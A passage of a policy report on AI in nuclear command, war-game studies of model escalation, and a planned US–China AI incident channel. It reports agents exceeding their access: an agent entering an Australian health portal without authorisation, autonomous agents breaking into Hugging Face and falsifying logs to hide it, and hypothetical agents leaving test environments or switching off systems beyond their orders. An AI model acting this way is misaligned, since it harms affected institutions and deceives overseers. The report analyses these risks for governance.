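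Press reports give a figure of 95 per cent for two different results from the paper. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached the level of tactical use, also in 95 per cent. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the signalling result in its headline and quotes Payne on tactical use further down. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the tactical-use result as 20 of 21 games. That share is higher than any single model's because a game counts if either side reaches the level. In the one exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

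Some of the 20 games may not have included a nuclear strike. Payne counts everything above a certain step on his ladder as tactical use, and two of those higher steps are threats. He mentions three occasions on which a model threatened a strategic attack before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

No model chose any of the eight actions that gave something up, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves. Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models, but it escalated sharply in games with a fixed last turn and won six of eight.

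The rules explain part of this. Territory moved towards whichever side had chosen the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead ended the game. Strategic threats gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one, the player read that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. A person who wanted to win might have escalated too, but Payne did not have people play the same game. He accepts that 21 games are too few to establish every finding with confidence. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the study had not been peer-reviewed.

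Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI, tested eight American and Chinese models with no opponent and no score. They gave the models 151 written scenarios, 76 of which asked how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. The models chose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use, and answered every version of a question five times. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. Threats were much more common, and the share of answers that included either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

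These results conflict less with Payne's than they seem to, because he counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, or about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of such games would include it. For 95 per cent of games to include it, the chance per choice would have to be about 9 per cent. The different counting methods explain a good part of the gap, and Payne's rules and briefings probably explain much of the rest.

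For a leader who relies on such advice, the benchmark's most worrying finding may be that the models' answers were inconsistent. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, the model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

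Neither study tested a system known to be used in a real nuclear command. A military tool would have its own instructions, secret data and trained staff, and might behave better or worse than a commercial model. Newer models have also replaced those that Payne tested. Neither study measured how a leader responds to machine advice, although the Lima statement relies on the leader's judgement. The simulations still suggest that a defence ministry should test any such tool repeatedly, with and without deadlines, before it lets officers consult it in a crisis.

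### The UN resolution and the votes against it

A year after the Lima meeting, a majority of UN members tried to extend human control from the decision to use nuclear weapons to the whole command system. UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. It urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to report voluntarily on how they carry out these policies. It also put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

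The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against the resolution, but the summary does not show whether they voted for it, abstained or were absent.

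That record gives no reasons, but votes on the same day offer some clues. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea also opposed a milder resolution on military AI, which arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, and another on autonomous weapons, so they seem to object to UN work on military AI more generally. Britain and France opposed neither, so their objection was probably to the nuclear text itself. It covers entire communications systems as well as the launch decision, includes a request that governments publish doctrine they prefer to keep vague, and repeatedly refers to the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

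Governments could oppose the resolution and still support human control over nuclear weapons. The preamble cites the Lima affirmation and the Franco-British policy as examples for others, yet three of the four governments behind them voted no. They will apparently state the principle in their own words but resist a version that other countries write and ask them to report on. Wording on human control also disappeared from the draft during negotiations at the NPT review conference in spring 2026, which fits this pattern.

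### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

Even a perfect rule on launch decisions would not stop an AI system from attacking the other side's command network. In *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Brookings Institution in September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University propose that the United States and China agree to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command or vital infrastructure. The agreement would include a shared definition of human control. Jiang also suggests a hotline.

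Such a rule is meant to prevent a crisis feared by the experts cited by AsiaOne, in which a government cannot tell whether a rival disrupted its command network on purpose. If the government suspected that the rival was trying to prevent it from retaliating, it might use its nuclear weapons before it lost the ability to do so. An AI agent could cause this situation within minutes, before any official on its own side knew about it. Kimball describes a similar risk with physical weapons, since autonomous systems with AI-generated targeting plans might hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke a nuclear response.

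Under the proposed rule, either government could still order an attack on nuclear command, and a deliberate attack might be just as dangerous as an accidental one. A complete ban would protect both sides better, but it would be much harder to negotiate. Armed forces may want to keep the option for wartime, and intelligence services may need the same network access for spying that an attacker would need for sabotage. A rule about who starts an attack would let both keep that access.

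Much would depend on what "start" means. Suppose an officer orders an AI agent to cut the electricity supply to a naval base. The agent finds a control system that supplies both the base and an early-warning radar, and switches it off. A human started the operation, but nobody chose to blind the radar. A stronger rule would require a person to approve each target and the agent to stop when it reaches a system its orders do not cover. That would make the agent slower and less useful, so commanders might well oppose it.

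At present, a government might excuse an attack by one of its AI agents as a malfunction. Under the agreement, an attack would be a violation even if the agent began it by itself, which gives each side a reason to keep its agents well away from the other's command systems. But it also gives a government a reason to hide a genuine accident, just when a quick admission might calm its rival. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing to treat an accident more leniently if the responsible side reports it at once.

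### Two states, one promise

The need for a shared definition is clearest in the nuclear case. Two states could both declare that a human will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

In State A, software sorts the signals from radars and satellites, but officers also see the original data and can reject an alarm. Advisers prepare the options themselves, and the president hears their disagreements. No launch happens unless the president orders it.

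In State B, software combines the signals into a single estimate, recommends one response and prepares the launch message. The president sees the estimate and the recommendation, has three minutes to decide, and presses a button to confirm. The software has been right in every exercise so far.

Both declarations are true, but State B's president has no independent information and little time, so the decision may amount to approving whatever the machine has produced. State B could go further: in peacetime, its president could authorise the software to launch if the capital stops responding. Its lawyers could argue that a human had still made the decision in advance.

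A definition that distinguished the two states would have to specify what information the leader needs apart from the machine's estimate, whether silence can ever lead to a launch, and whether an authorisation given in advance counts as control. The existing statements don't settle these questions, and their terms differ. Biden and Xi spoke of "control", the General Assembly of "control and oversight", and Britain and France of "control and involvement". Under the "human in the loop" principle, the system needs a person's approval. Kimball considers this principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone to account.

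A strict definition of human control would burden some states more than others. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes much less. A government confident that its submarines would survive a first strike can use a slow and careful procedure. A government that expects to lose most of its weapons, or its leaders, in the first few minutes has a stronger reason to automate, and it may think a minimum time for deliberation favours its better-protected rival.

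### Are such pledges worth having?

Sceptics object that promises of human control require no concessions and that nobody can check them. Sullivan's own remarks support the first objection. If neither country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, neither gave anything up by promising not to. The second objection is also largely right, because a software update could remove the need for a person's approval overnight without any change that satellites could detect. DiNanno, who dismisses arms control without verification, can hardly give much weight to a sentence in a summit readout.

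However, a state that promises human control may give up a way to make its nuclear threats more credible. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggests nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system stands behind them, because people then have less power to hold back. The state would also find it difficult to gain this advantage by cheating, since an automatic threat only frightens a rival who knows about it, and revealing the system would publicly break the promise.

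A government that used automation to speed up warnings or shorten the list of options for its leader would have no reason to disclose it. The Lima statement does not clearly forbid either use, and outsiders could not detect them. The pledge is therefore most reliable against an openly automatic launch system, and weak against gradual automation that leaves a person with the final say but takes away the time and information needed to use it.

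Defenders reply that a pledge sets expectations and opens the way to further talks. The argument about expectations is more convincing. The General Assembly has cited the Lima affirmation and called on other states to make similar ones. Officials in either capital who oppose a plan to automate can point to their own president's commitment. This would not stop a determined leader, but most decisions about military software are made at lower levels.

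The evidence on further talks is less encouraging. In September 2026, almost two years after Lima, Kimball wrote that the nuclear-armed states had failed to hold sustained discussions on how each planned to put the principle into practice. He blamed the Trump administration in particular for not engaging constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons. Three-way talks on AI in nuclear command did take place before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026. The Lima statement may have made them easier to arrange by providing wording that Washington and Beijing had already accepted, but its influence is hard to establish because the talks came two years later, after a change of administration.

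Kimball proposes ways to give the principle more substance. Military officials would report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, independent auditors would check their practices, and technical experts would discuss automatic "firebreaks" that block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Audits look the least likely because, as Coe and Vaynman point out, close monitoring can endanger the state that allows it. Reporting is less intrusive. A government could lie in its reports, but its rival's experts would at least have specific claims to question and compare with their own intelligence.

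He also proposes that the nuclear powers move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This is a much larger concession than agreeing to a sentence about human control, and a country that fears a surprise attack may refuse it. But it does not depend on a shared definition or on trust in anyone's software. A leader who can wait several hours before responding has time to find out whether an alarm is false, even if a machine produced the alarm and recommended the response.

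## The US–China channel for AI incidents

Even with time to check an alarm, a leader may need information that only the other side has. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, such as an agent breaking into a foreign network without orders. Each government's account of the agreement covers the channel in one sentence, and most of the details needed to make it work are still undecided.

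### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China brought in its science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator as supporting agencies. China seemed to value the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had with earlier talks on climate change.

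Sullivan met Wang Yi, the Communist Party's senior foreign affairs official, in Beijing that August. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI* noted at the time that the Chinese press release pointed to a second round of AI talks. That round apparently never took place. Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* in early September that the Geneva meeting, held more than two years earlier, was still the last official dialogue.

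Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry confirmed it on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent expected meetings to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical talks rather than political ones, and would spend another month consulting internally on which ministries should attend.

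By then the subject had moved to trade negotiators on both sides, who now coordinated AI issues, according to a May analysis from Fudan University that cited Reuters. One practical reason, according to the analysis, was that the trade teams met often and had a stable line to each other. The analysis also predicted that the AI talks would lean towards trade matters such as export controls. Officials outside the trade teams had a few contacts too. Domino Theory reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 gathering in North Carolina around the start of September.

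China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first formal session of the US–China AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent led for the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China. They met in the New York offices of JPMorgan Chase, according to an essay on confidence-building measures for AI in the American military affairs magazine War on the Rocks (2026). American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent argued for "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers.

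The two countries had little time to work out the details. People close to the Chinese negotiators said that the schedule had been very tight and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November, according to *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a piece by the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian.

### Two texts of one agreement

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council released its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both.

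| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The US and Chinese accounts agree in substance but use different terms for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the State Council wrote "AI" throughout the passage. The difference is probably harmless while the US administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. A later administration that took the term literally could argue that an accident with an ordinary system was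 not an "SI incident" and that it therefore did not have to notify China.

The gaps the two texts share are more serious. Neither defines an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line. Wu's two questions are linked, because a central banker could judge a market crash but would be little help with an intrusion into a hospital.

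The arrangement has no means of enforcement, and War on the Rocks classes it as a confidence-building measure. That is probably why the two governments could agree on it so quickly. Weeks earlier, according to ChinaTechNews, Trump had dismissed fears of a catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media had accused the American AI executive Dario Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. The two sides can use a channel for incidents without accepting each other's view of the danger.

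### Bessent's speech and the November round

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation on 10 November, at the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that Washington had established the dialogue at Trump's direction. He said it was partly meant to prevent misunderstandings. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

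The September sentences on the channel do not include the word "serious", so Bessent may have been hinting at a threshold, though he did not say where it lay. Almost seven weeks after the two governments had agreed on the channel, he described them as still building it. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported from the same dinner that American officials would raise the subject with China at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

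Yuyuan Tantian had set out a demanding agenda for November. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what should happen when a government fails to report. The last item goes well beyond a voluntary measure. If Chinese negotiators want it, they are asking for a stronger obligation than the American side has publicly offered.

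It is unclear whether the planned round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN, gave the date as 27 November and placed the preparations under the trade consultation mechanism. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the meeting as planned for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a result. Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese readout cited in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, they pledged greater cooperation on AI. The reported outcomes did not include rules for the channel.

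This silence is weak evidence of failure, because officials can work out telephone numbers and message formats without telling the press. But they can't keep the whole arrangement private, because an AI company that discovers a problem at night has to know that the channel exists and whom to call.

### What the Cold War channels did

American reporters have likened the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union built several kinds of channel, and the differences between them matter for AI.

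The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between their leaders. It carried written text, which gave translators time to work and left a record. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate, which Soviet forces could not tell from watching the flight.

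The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with more routine dangers. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and a collision or a mock attack could have started a fight. The agreement gave captains rules for keeping their distance and signalling their intentions, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. AI developers have no comparable rules for their agents. One such rule might require every agent under test to carry a mark identifying its developer, as a ship flies a flag. An agent that hides its tracks might remove the mark, but the rule would still help with agents that stray by mistake.

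In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. The centres exchange notices in agreed formats about events such as missile launches. Most of the work is routine, which keeps the staff in practice and helps them notice when something is unusual. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' role to information technology crises, including cyber incidents.

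President Barack Obama used the link on 31 October 2016 to warn Putin about Russian interference in the American election. Unlike Johnson's message, Obama's accused the other side of a deliberate act, which the Russian government already knew about. An AI channel would probably carry both kinds of message. It can clear up a misunderstanding, but it can't end a hostile operation that the other government has ordered.

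For most AI incidents, the risk reduction centre looks like a better model than the leaders' hotline. Very few incidents will deserve a president's attention, and an office that handles small notices every month is more likely to handle a large one well. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

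Even established arrangements can lapse. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks counts this ease of withdrawal among the weaknesses of confidence-building measures, along with the risk that negotiating them becomes an end in itself. But it also sees an advantage in them, because a departure from expected behaviour can serve as an early warning. If China had sent a notice every few weeks for two years and then stopped, American officials would know that something had changed.

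### An agent in a health database

Two incidents in 2026, neither ordered by anyone in the US government, show what the channel might have to handle. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health data. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents then tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

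Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington, but China would have much more. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, considers it unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

Suppose an American company is testing an agent. The agent leaves its test environment and enters a patient database run by a Chinese health authority. It reads some records but changes nothing.

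The incident first has to be noticed, either by the company's engineers, who may see that the agent has gone where it should not, or by the Chinese authority, which may find an intruder in its database. The Hugging Face case suggests that the victim will often know first. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. During a similar week-long delay in the imagined case, Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to computers in the United States without knowing what caused it, and the American government could not tell them because it would not know either.

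For the channel to work, a company that learns of an incident must tell its own government, but the September agreement doesn't require companies to do so. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a requirement, a company's lawyers may advise it to fix the fault and keep quiet, because disclosure could bring lawsuits and few firms would want to cause a diplomatic quarrel.

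Reporting delays also add up. If the company took seven days to identify its agent, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack ended, then used the full three days it had to report to Washington, and officials took one more day to decide, China would receive the notice eleven days after the intrusion. A shorter legal deadline would save two days at most. Faster detection would save more, so requiring companies to keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do might help the channel more than a strict reporting rule.

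The American officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, and gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The table applies both thresholds to several versions of the case.

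| What the agent does | Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to enter the database and fails | No notice | No notice |
| Reads patient records | Notice | Probably no notice |
| Shuts down a hospital's computers | Notice | Notice |
| Enters a missile-warning network and changes nothing | Notice | Unclear |

Triolo's threshold is easier to apply, because officials need to establish only that the agent got in. But if companies run thousands of agents, it could produce many trivial notices, and the receiving office might start to ignore them. A threshold based on harm would produce fewer notices, but the harm may not be known for weeks.

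The last row shows why harm is a poor guide for military systems. An agent that only looks around a warning network does no damage, yet its presence might frighten the other side more than a hospital closure would. Sisson told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. The best rule may therefore be to require immediate notice of any entry into a listed critical system, but only of serious harm in other systems. The difficulty is that each government would have to tell its rival which networks it considers critical, though listing general categories, such as hospitals and power grids, would reveal less than naming specific networks.

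Some dangerous incidents would fall outside both thresholds. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China during the American operation against Iran in spring 2026, but it gives few details, so the claim needs caution. In such a case, no agent enters any system, and the misled government may not discover its error until it has moved its forces. Even then, it might hesitate to tell a rival that it had nearly acted on a false report.

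### What the message says and whether to believe it

AsiaOne describes a proposal by Jiang for a military hotline. Jiang wants a government to be able to tell its rival that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In the imagined case, a first notice might read: "On 3 March an AI agent under test at an American company entered a health database in your country. No US government body ordered this. The company has stopped the agent. We do not yet know whether it copied records. We will write again within twelve hours."

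The notice leaves out how the agent got in. The Chinese authority would want to know so it could close the gap, but a full description might show hackers how to repeat the intrusion and might reveal what the company's model can do. The two governments could agree in advance that a notice contains only the time, the system affected, the agent's current status and a contact person. Technical staff could discuss repairs separately.

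China can check some of this. Its own logs should show an intruder at the stated time, and the activity should stop at the time the Americans say they stopped it. But China cannot check the most important claim, that no US government body gave the order.

How much China should believe a US claim that an intrusion was accidental depends heavily on when the notice arrives. A spy who has got into a database does not normally want its owner to find out, so an innocent government is much more likely than a guilty one to send an early notice. Once China has found the intrusion and complained, an innocent government and a guilty one would both say it was an accident.

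The effect can be put into illustrative numbers. Assume that China begins by thinking an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely.

| Timing of the American message | Chance of sending it after an accident | Chance of sending it after a deliberate attack | Resulting chance that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before China has found the intrusion | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| After China has complained | 95% | 90% | 51% |

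The early notice raises China's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to 86 per cent, because the chance of such a notice is 60 per cent after an accident and 10 per cent after a deliberate attack. The late explanation barely changes this estimate. Early notice would be much less useful if China suspected American intelligence services of using such messages as cover once they had taken what they wanted. If the chance of a notice after a deliberate attack were 40 per cent instead of 10, the early notice would raise China's estimate only to 60 per cent.

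This is a problem if the channel is first used after the victim has complained, which the Hugging Face timetable suggests would often happen. The government would then need other evidence. It could punish the company publicly or offer the company's records to technical experts from both sides, although a company may refuse to show its logs to a rival state. A history of accurate notices would also help, because the receiving government could judge the sender's word by earlier cases. Yuyuan Tantian makes the related point that without a notification system, the two countries cannot build up the record of cases they need to understand how such risks develop.

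### Delay, secrecy and the trade talks

A notice is of little use if nobody answers. Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies has questioned the value of the existing US–China military crisis line, because Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. AsiaOne quotes her as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Junior officers have little freedom to act alone. Beijing took a month to choose delegates for the AI talks, which fits her description.

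Freeman's criticism applies more to messages from Beijing than to messages from Washington. If the agent is American, a Chinese duty officer only has to receive the notice and pass it upwards, and the information is useful even if Beijing takes three days to reply. If the agent is Chinese, somebody in Beijing has to approve an admission to Washington before anything goes out, and Freeman expects that decision to be slow. The balloon dispute was a case of this second kind, because China had something to explain. The two governments could shorten the delay by approving the form of a first notice in advance, so that a technical office could send "under investigation" on its own authority. China's leaders would have to be willing to delegate that authority.

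A channel between people would be too slow for some incidents. Jiang describes a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. This exchange could be over while an interpreter was still reading the first message. A channel would help only afterwards, when the two governments were deciding whether to retaliate deliberately. Preventing the initial exchange would require limits on what defensive systems may do without approval.

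Secrecy may be the harder obstacle on the American side. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of high tension, but that its durability depends on how the two governments protect sensitive information. A notice reveals that a company's agent can get into a certain kind of system. It could also expose an intelligence operation. If the United States told China that an agent had been in its health database, Chinese investigators would search that network closely and might find an American operation already there. American intelligence services would therefore have a reason to argue against sending the notice, as would China's services when the agent is Chinese.

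Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff run the channel, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. This would suit the routine work, but such an office may not know what its country's intelligence services are doing. Its staff could sincerely tell the other side that an intrusion was an accident and be wrong. The channel might lose much of its credibility after even one such mistake.

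Linking the AI dialogue to the trade talks adds a political risk. Trade negotiators gave the dialogue a working connection when the diplomats' own talks had lapsed. But the officials who lead it also deal with tariffs and chip controls, and those disputes worsened in the autumn. In mid-November the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. In early December China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If Beijing suspended the trade consultations in protest, it might also suspend the incident channel, when suspicion was high and the channel was most useful. The channel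 would be safer in a separate office with its own staff.

These difficulties lead most of the American specialists to expect modest results. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September outcome may be close to the most the two countries can achieve. In his view, the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He still sees value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but that Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a small agreement could support later ones.

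Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent could see later talks covering a wider range of topics, including how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Sam Bresnick of CSET thinks the realistic first step is just a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. The break-ins by AI agents at Hugging Face and the Australian portal would suit that conversation, because China was not involved in either case and American officials could discuss them without admitting to anything new.

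The two governments could also test the channel with little effort. After the May summit, aisafetychina summarised comments by a Chinese specialist who proposed joint or parallel exercises based on AI accidents. Each side could send the other a practice notice at an unannounced hour and measure how long the reply takes. If Freeman is right about Beijing, the first replies will be slow, and it would be better to learn that in an exercise than during a real incident, such as an unexplained agent inside a hospital network.

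## Keeping dangerous AI capabilities from non-state groups

An incident channel mainly helps after something has gone wrong. To prevent criminals and terrorists from getting dangerous help from AI, the United States and China would have to influence what companies let their models do and how companies secure those models. This looks like the easiest part of AI security to agree on because neither government wants to help terrorists, but agreement is harder when a measure that keeps a capability from terrorists also keeps it from the rival state.

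The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS have discussed the subject in a Track II dialogue, meaning talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments. The dialogue began in 2019, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits its survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust. In January 2026 two American and two Chinese participants published a set of short essays on non-state actors.

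### Chan's three proposals

Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, points out that anyone can use a frontier model for a few hundred dollars. He proposes that the two governments:

- agree on common guidelines for what models may output on cyber, chemical and biological subjects;
- exchange information about people who have tried to misuse models;
- set up emergency contacts for a crisis in which an attacker has disguised where the attack came from.

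The guidelines would prevent what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which a user looks for the least restrictive model in either country. For example, a criminal group might search both countries' models for ones that would help it break into a hospital's computers and make a poison.

| Request | American model | Chinese model | Where the group gets help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a hospital's computers | Helps | Refuses | American model |
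| Make a poison | Refuses | Helps | Chinese model |

Suppose an American company's AI model refuses to help make poisons but will help with cyberattacks, while a Chinese company's model does the reverse. Each country can claim to be as careful as its rival, yet a non-state group can use the two models to get help with both. If only the American company tightens its rules, the group can still get help with the poison from the Chinese model. A shared minimum standard covering both subjects would close both gaps. Making models stricter in general might not, since a model that refuses to discuss Chinese politics may still answer a question about toxins.

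Hass and Chan returned to the subject before the May 2026 summit in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, where Chan described the guidelines as non-binding. Non-binding guidelines are easier to accept, but a company that loses customers because its model refuses too often would have little reason to follow them unless its government made them law.

The shared information would include the type of misuse, sample prompts and responses, and the user's probable aim. If a group tried an American model in March and a Chinese one in April, both companies might miss the pattern without this exchange. In January Chan also wanted the governments to share the possible identities of the people involved, but his May version mentions only "categories of threat actors". The narrower version is better because Chinese officials may define terrorism broadly, so an American company that passed on names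 could expose a dissident.

Emergency contacts would help if, for example, a gang in a third country attacked a Chinese port through servers it had rented in Virginia. Chinese investigators would see an American address and could use the contacts to ask Washington about it. American officials would then need to get the rental records from the hosting company and show Beijing who had paid for the servers, preferably within hours.

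### Qi's conditions and O'Hanlon's doubts

Qi Haotian of Peking University supports Chan's proposals but thinks their feasibility depends on three conditions. Cooperation should deal with specific dangerous uses, such as attacks on banks or help with pathogens, and leave political values aside. It should proceed in small, separate steps, beginning with safety practices that each country adopts in parallel. And it should not hold back legitimate development in China or in poorer countries.

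Qi also argues that the worst risks arise when AI capabilities combine with weak safeguards elsewhere. AI tools for designing organisms, for example, are most dangerous where laboratories have weak oversight and materials cross borders easily. If he is right, governments can reduce some of the danger by supervising laboratories better, without restricting AI. Washington could accept specific aims and small steps fairly easily, but the condition about development is harder to accept because Washington is trying to slow China's progress in AI.

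Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings thinks Chan's measures make sense but doubts they will be enough. Biological laboratories, like AI systems, leave little physical trace, and governments have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. He sees some promise in screening the people who use advanced tools for making DNA. He expects such efforts to work only if the major powers act with shared purpose, so he urges China and Taiwan to find a settlement that both can accept.

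That standard is too high. Washington and Moscow negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American troops. O'Hanlon's point about verification is stronger, but rules on what public models may output are unusually easy to check. If Beijing promised that Chinese models would refuse to help with pathogens, American testers could check by asking the models for such help. They could not do this with models that a company keeps internal.

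### How much AI helps with biology

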